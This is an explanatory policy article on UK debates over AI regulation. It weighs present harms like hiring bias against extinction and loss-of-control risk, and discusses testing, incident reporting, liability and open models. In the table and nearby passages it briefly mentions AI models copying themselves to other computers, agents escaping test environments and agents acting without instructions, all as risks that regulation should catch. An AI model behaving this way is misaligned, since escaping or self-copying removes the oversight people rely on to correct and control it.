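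Some of their safety decisions have also been expensive. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it "didn't refuse enough". On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to the Associated Press.

Other conduct is harder to reconcile with the warnings. Sam Altman suggested licences for powerful models in 2023 but opposed compulsory vetting before release in 2025. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government replied that AISI was still working closely with the company. Anthropic might sincerely want a law that also binds its rivals, but it could let AISI test its model without one.

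The same LBC story quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This would be a poor way to advertise, because customers would learn that the company doesn't know how to make its future products safe.

The people who dismissed the warning also had commercial interests. AltaML and Cohere sell AI to businesses, which may hesitate to buy a product they associate with human extinction. There is therefore reason to suspect the motives of both sides, but this is little help in judging which is right, since a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

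### Rules that would help with both

The most practical reply to the objection is that lawmakers often don't have to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. Testing, incident reporting and liability could all deal with both.

| Measure | Use against a present harm | Use against loss of control | Where the two uses differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check whether a hiring system rejects more women | Check whether a model can copy itself to other computers | The second check has to begin during development and needs different specialists |
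| Incident reporting | Report a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Report an agent that gets out of a test environment | An escape may have no victim to complain about it |
| Liability | Compensate someone whom a system treated unfairly | Make developers more careful about small accidents | Nobody could collect compensation after extinction |

The two concerns overlap most in hacking. Andy Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC. Better computer security would help against both criminals who use AI and an AI agent acting without instructions.

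Other proposals would help much more with one concern than the other. Ravi Naik, a data protection solicitor, told the human rights committee that suing a private company can cost more than a million pounds, Computer Weekly reported. He wanted legal aid to cover such cases. Legal aid could help a person whom an AI system had treated unfairly, while a ban on superintelligence would do almost nothing for them. But legal aid would do almost nothing to keep superintelligence under control.

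Proposals for AI laws also compete for legislative time. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a bill and a regulator to protect people's rights, while the business committee wants them for safety and security. Ministers could combine the two proposals, but they would still have to decide what the regulator's first specialists worked on. If they have time for only one narrow bill, at least one committee will not get what it wants.

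The two concerns conflict more directly over open models. Naik argued that companies' appeals to trade secrecy are often a smokescreen, since regulators could examine many of the underlying models on Hugging Face. The business committee wants stronger safeguards before anyone releases a model that can't be withdrawn afterwards. Requiring the most capable models to stay closed might make an escape less likely, but it would also leave people investigating discrimination with less to examine.
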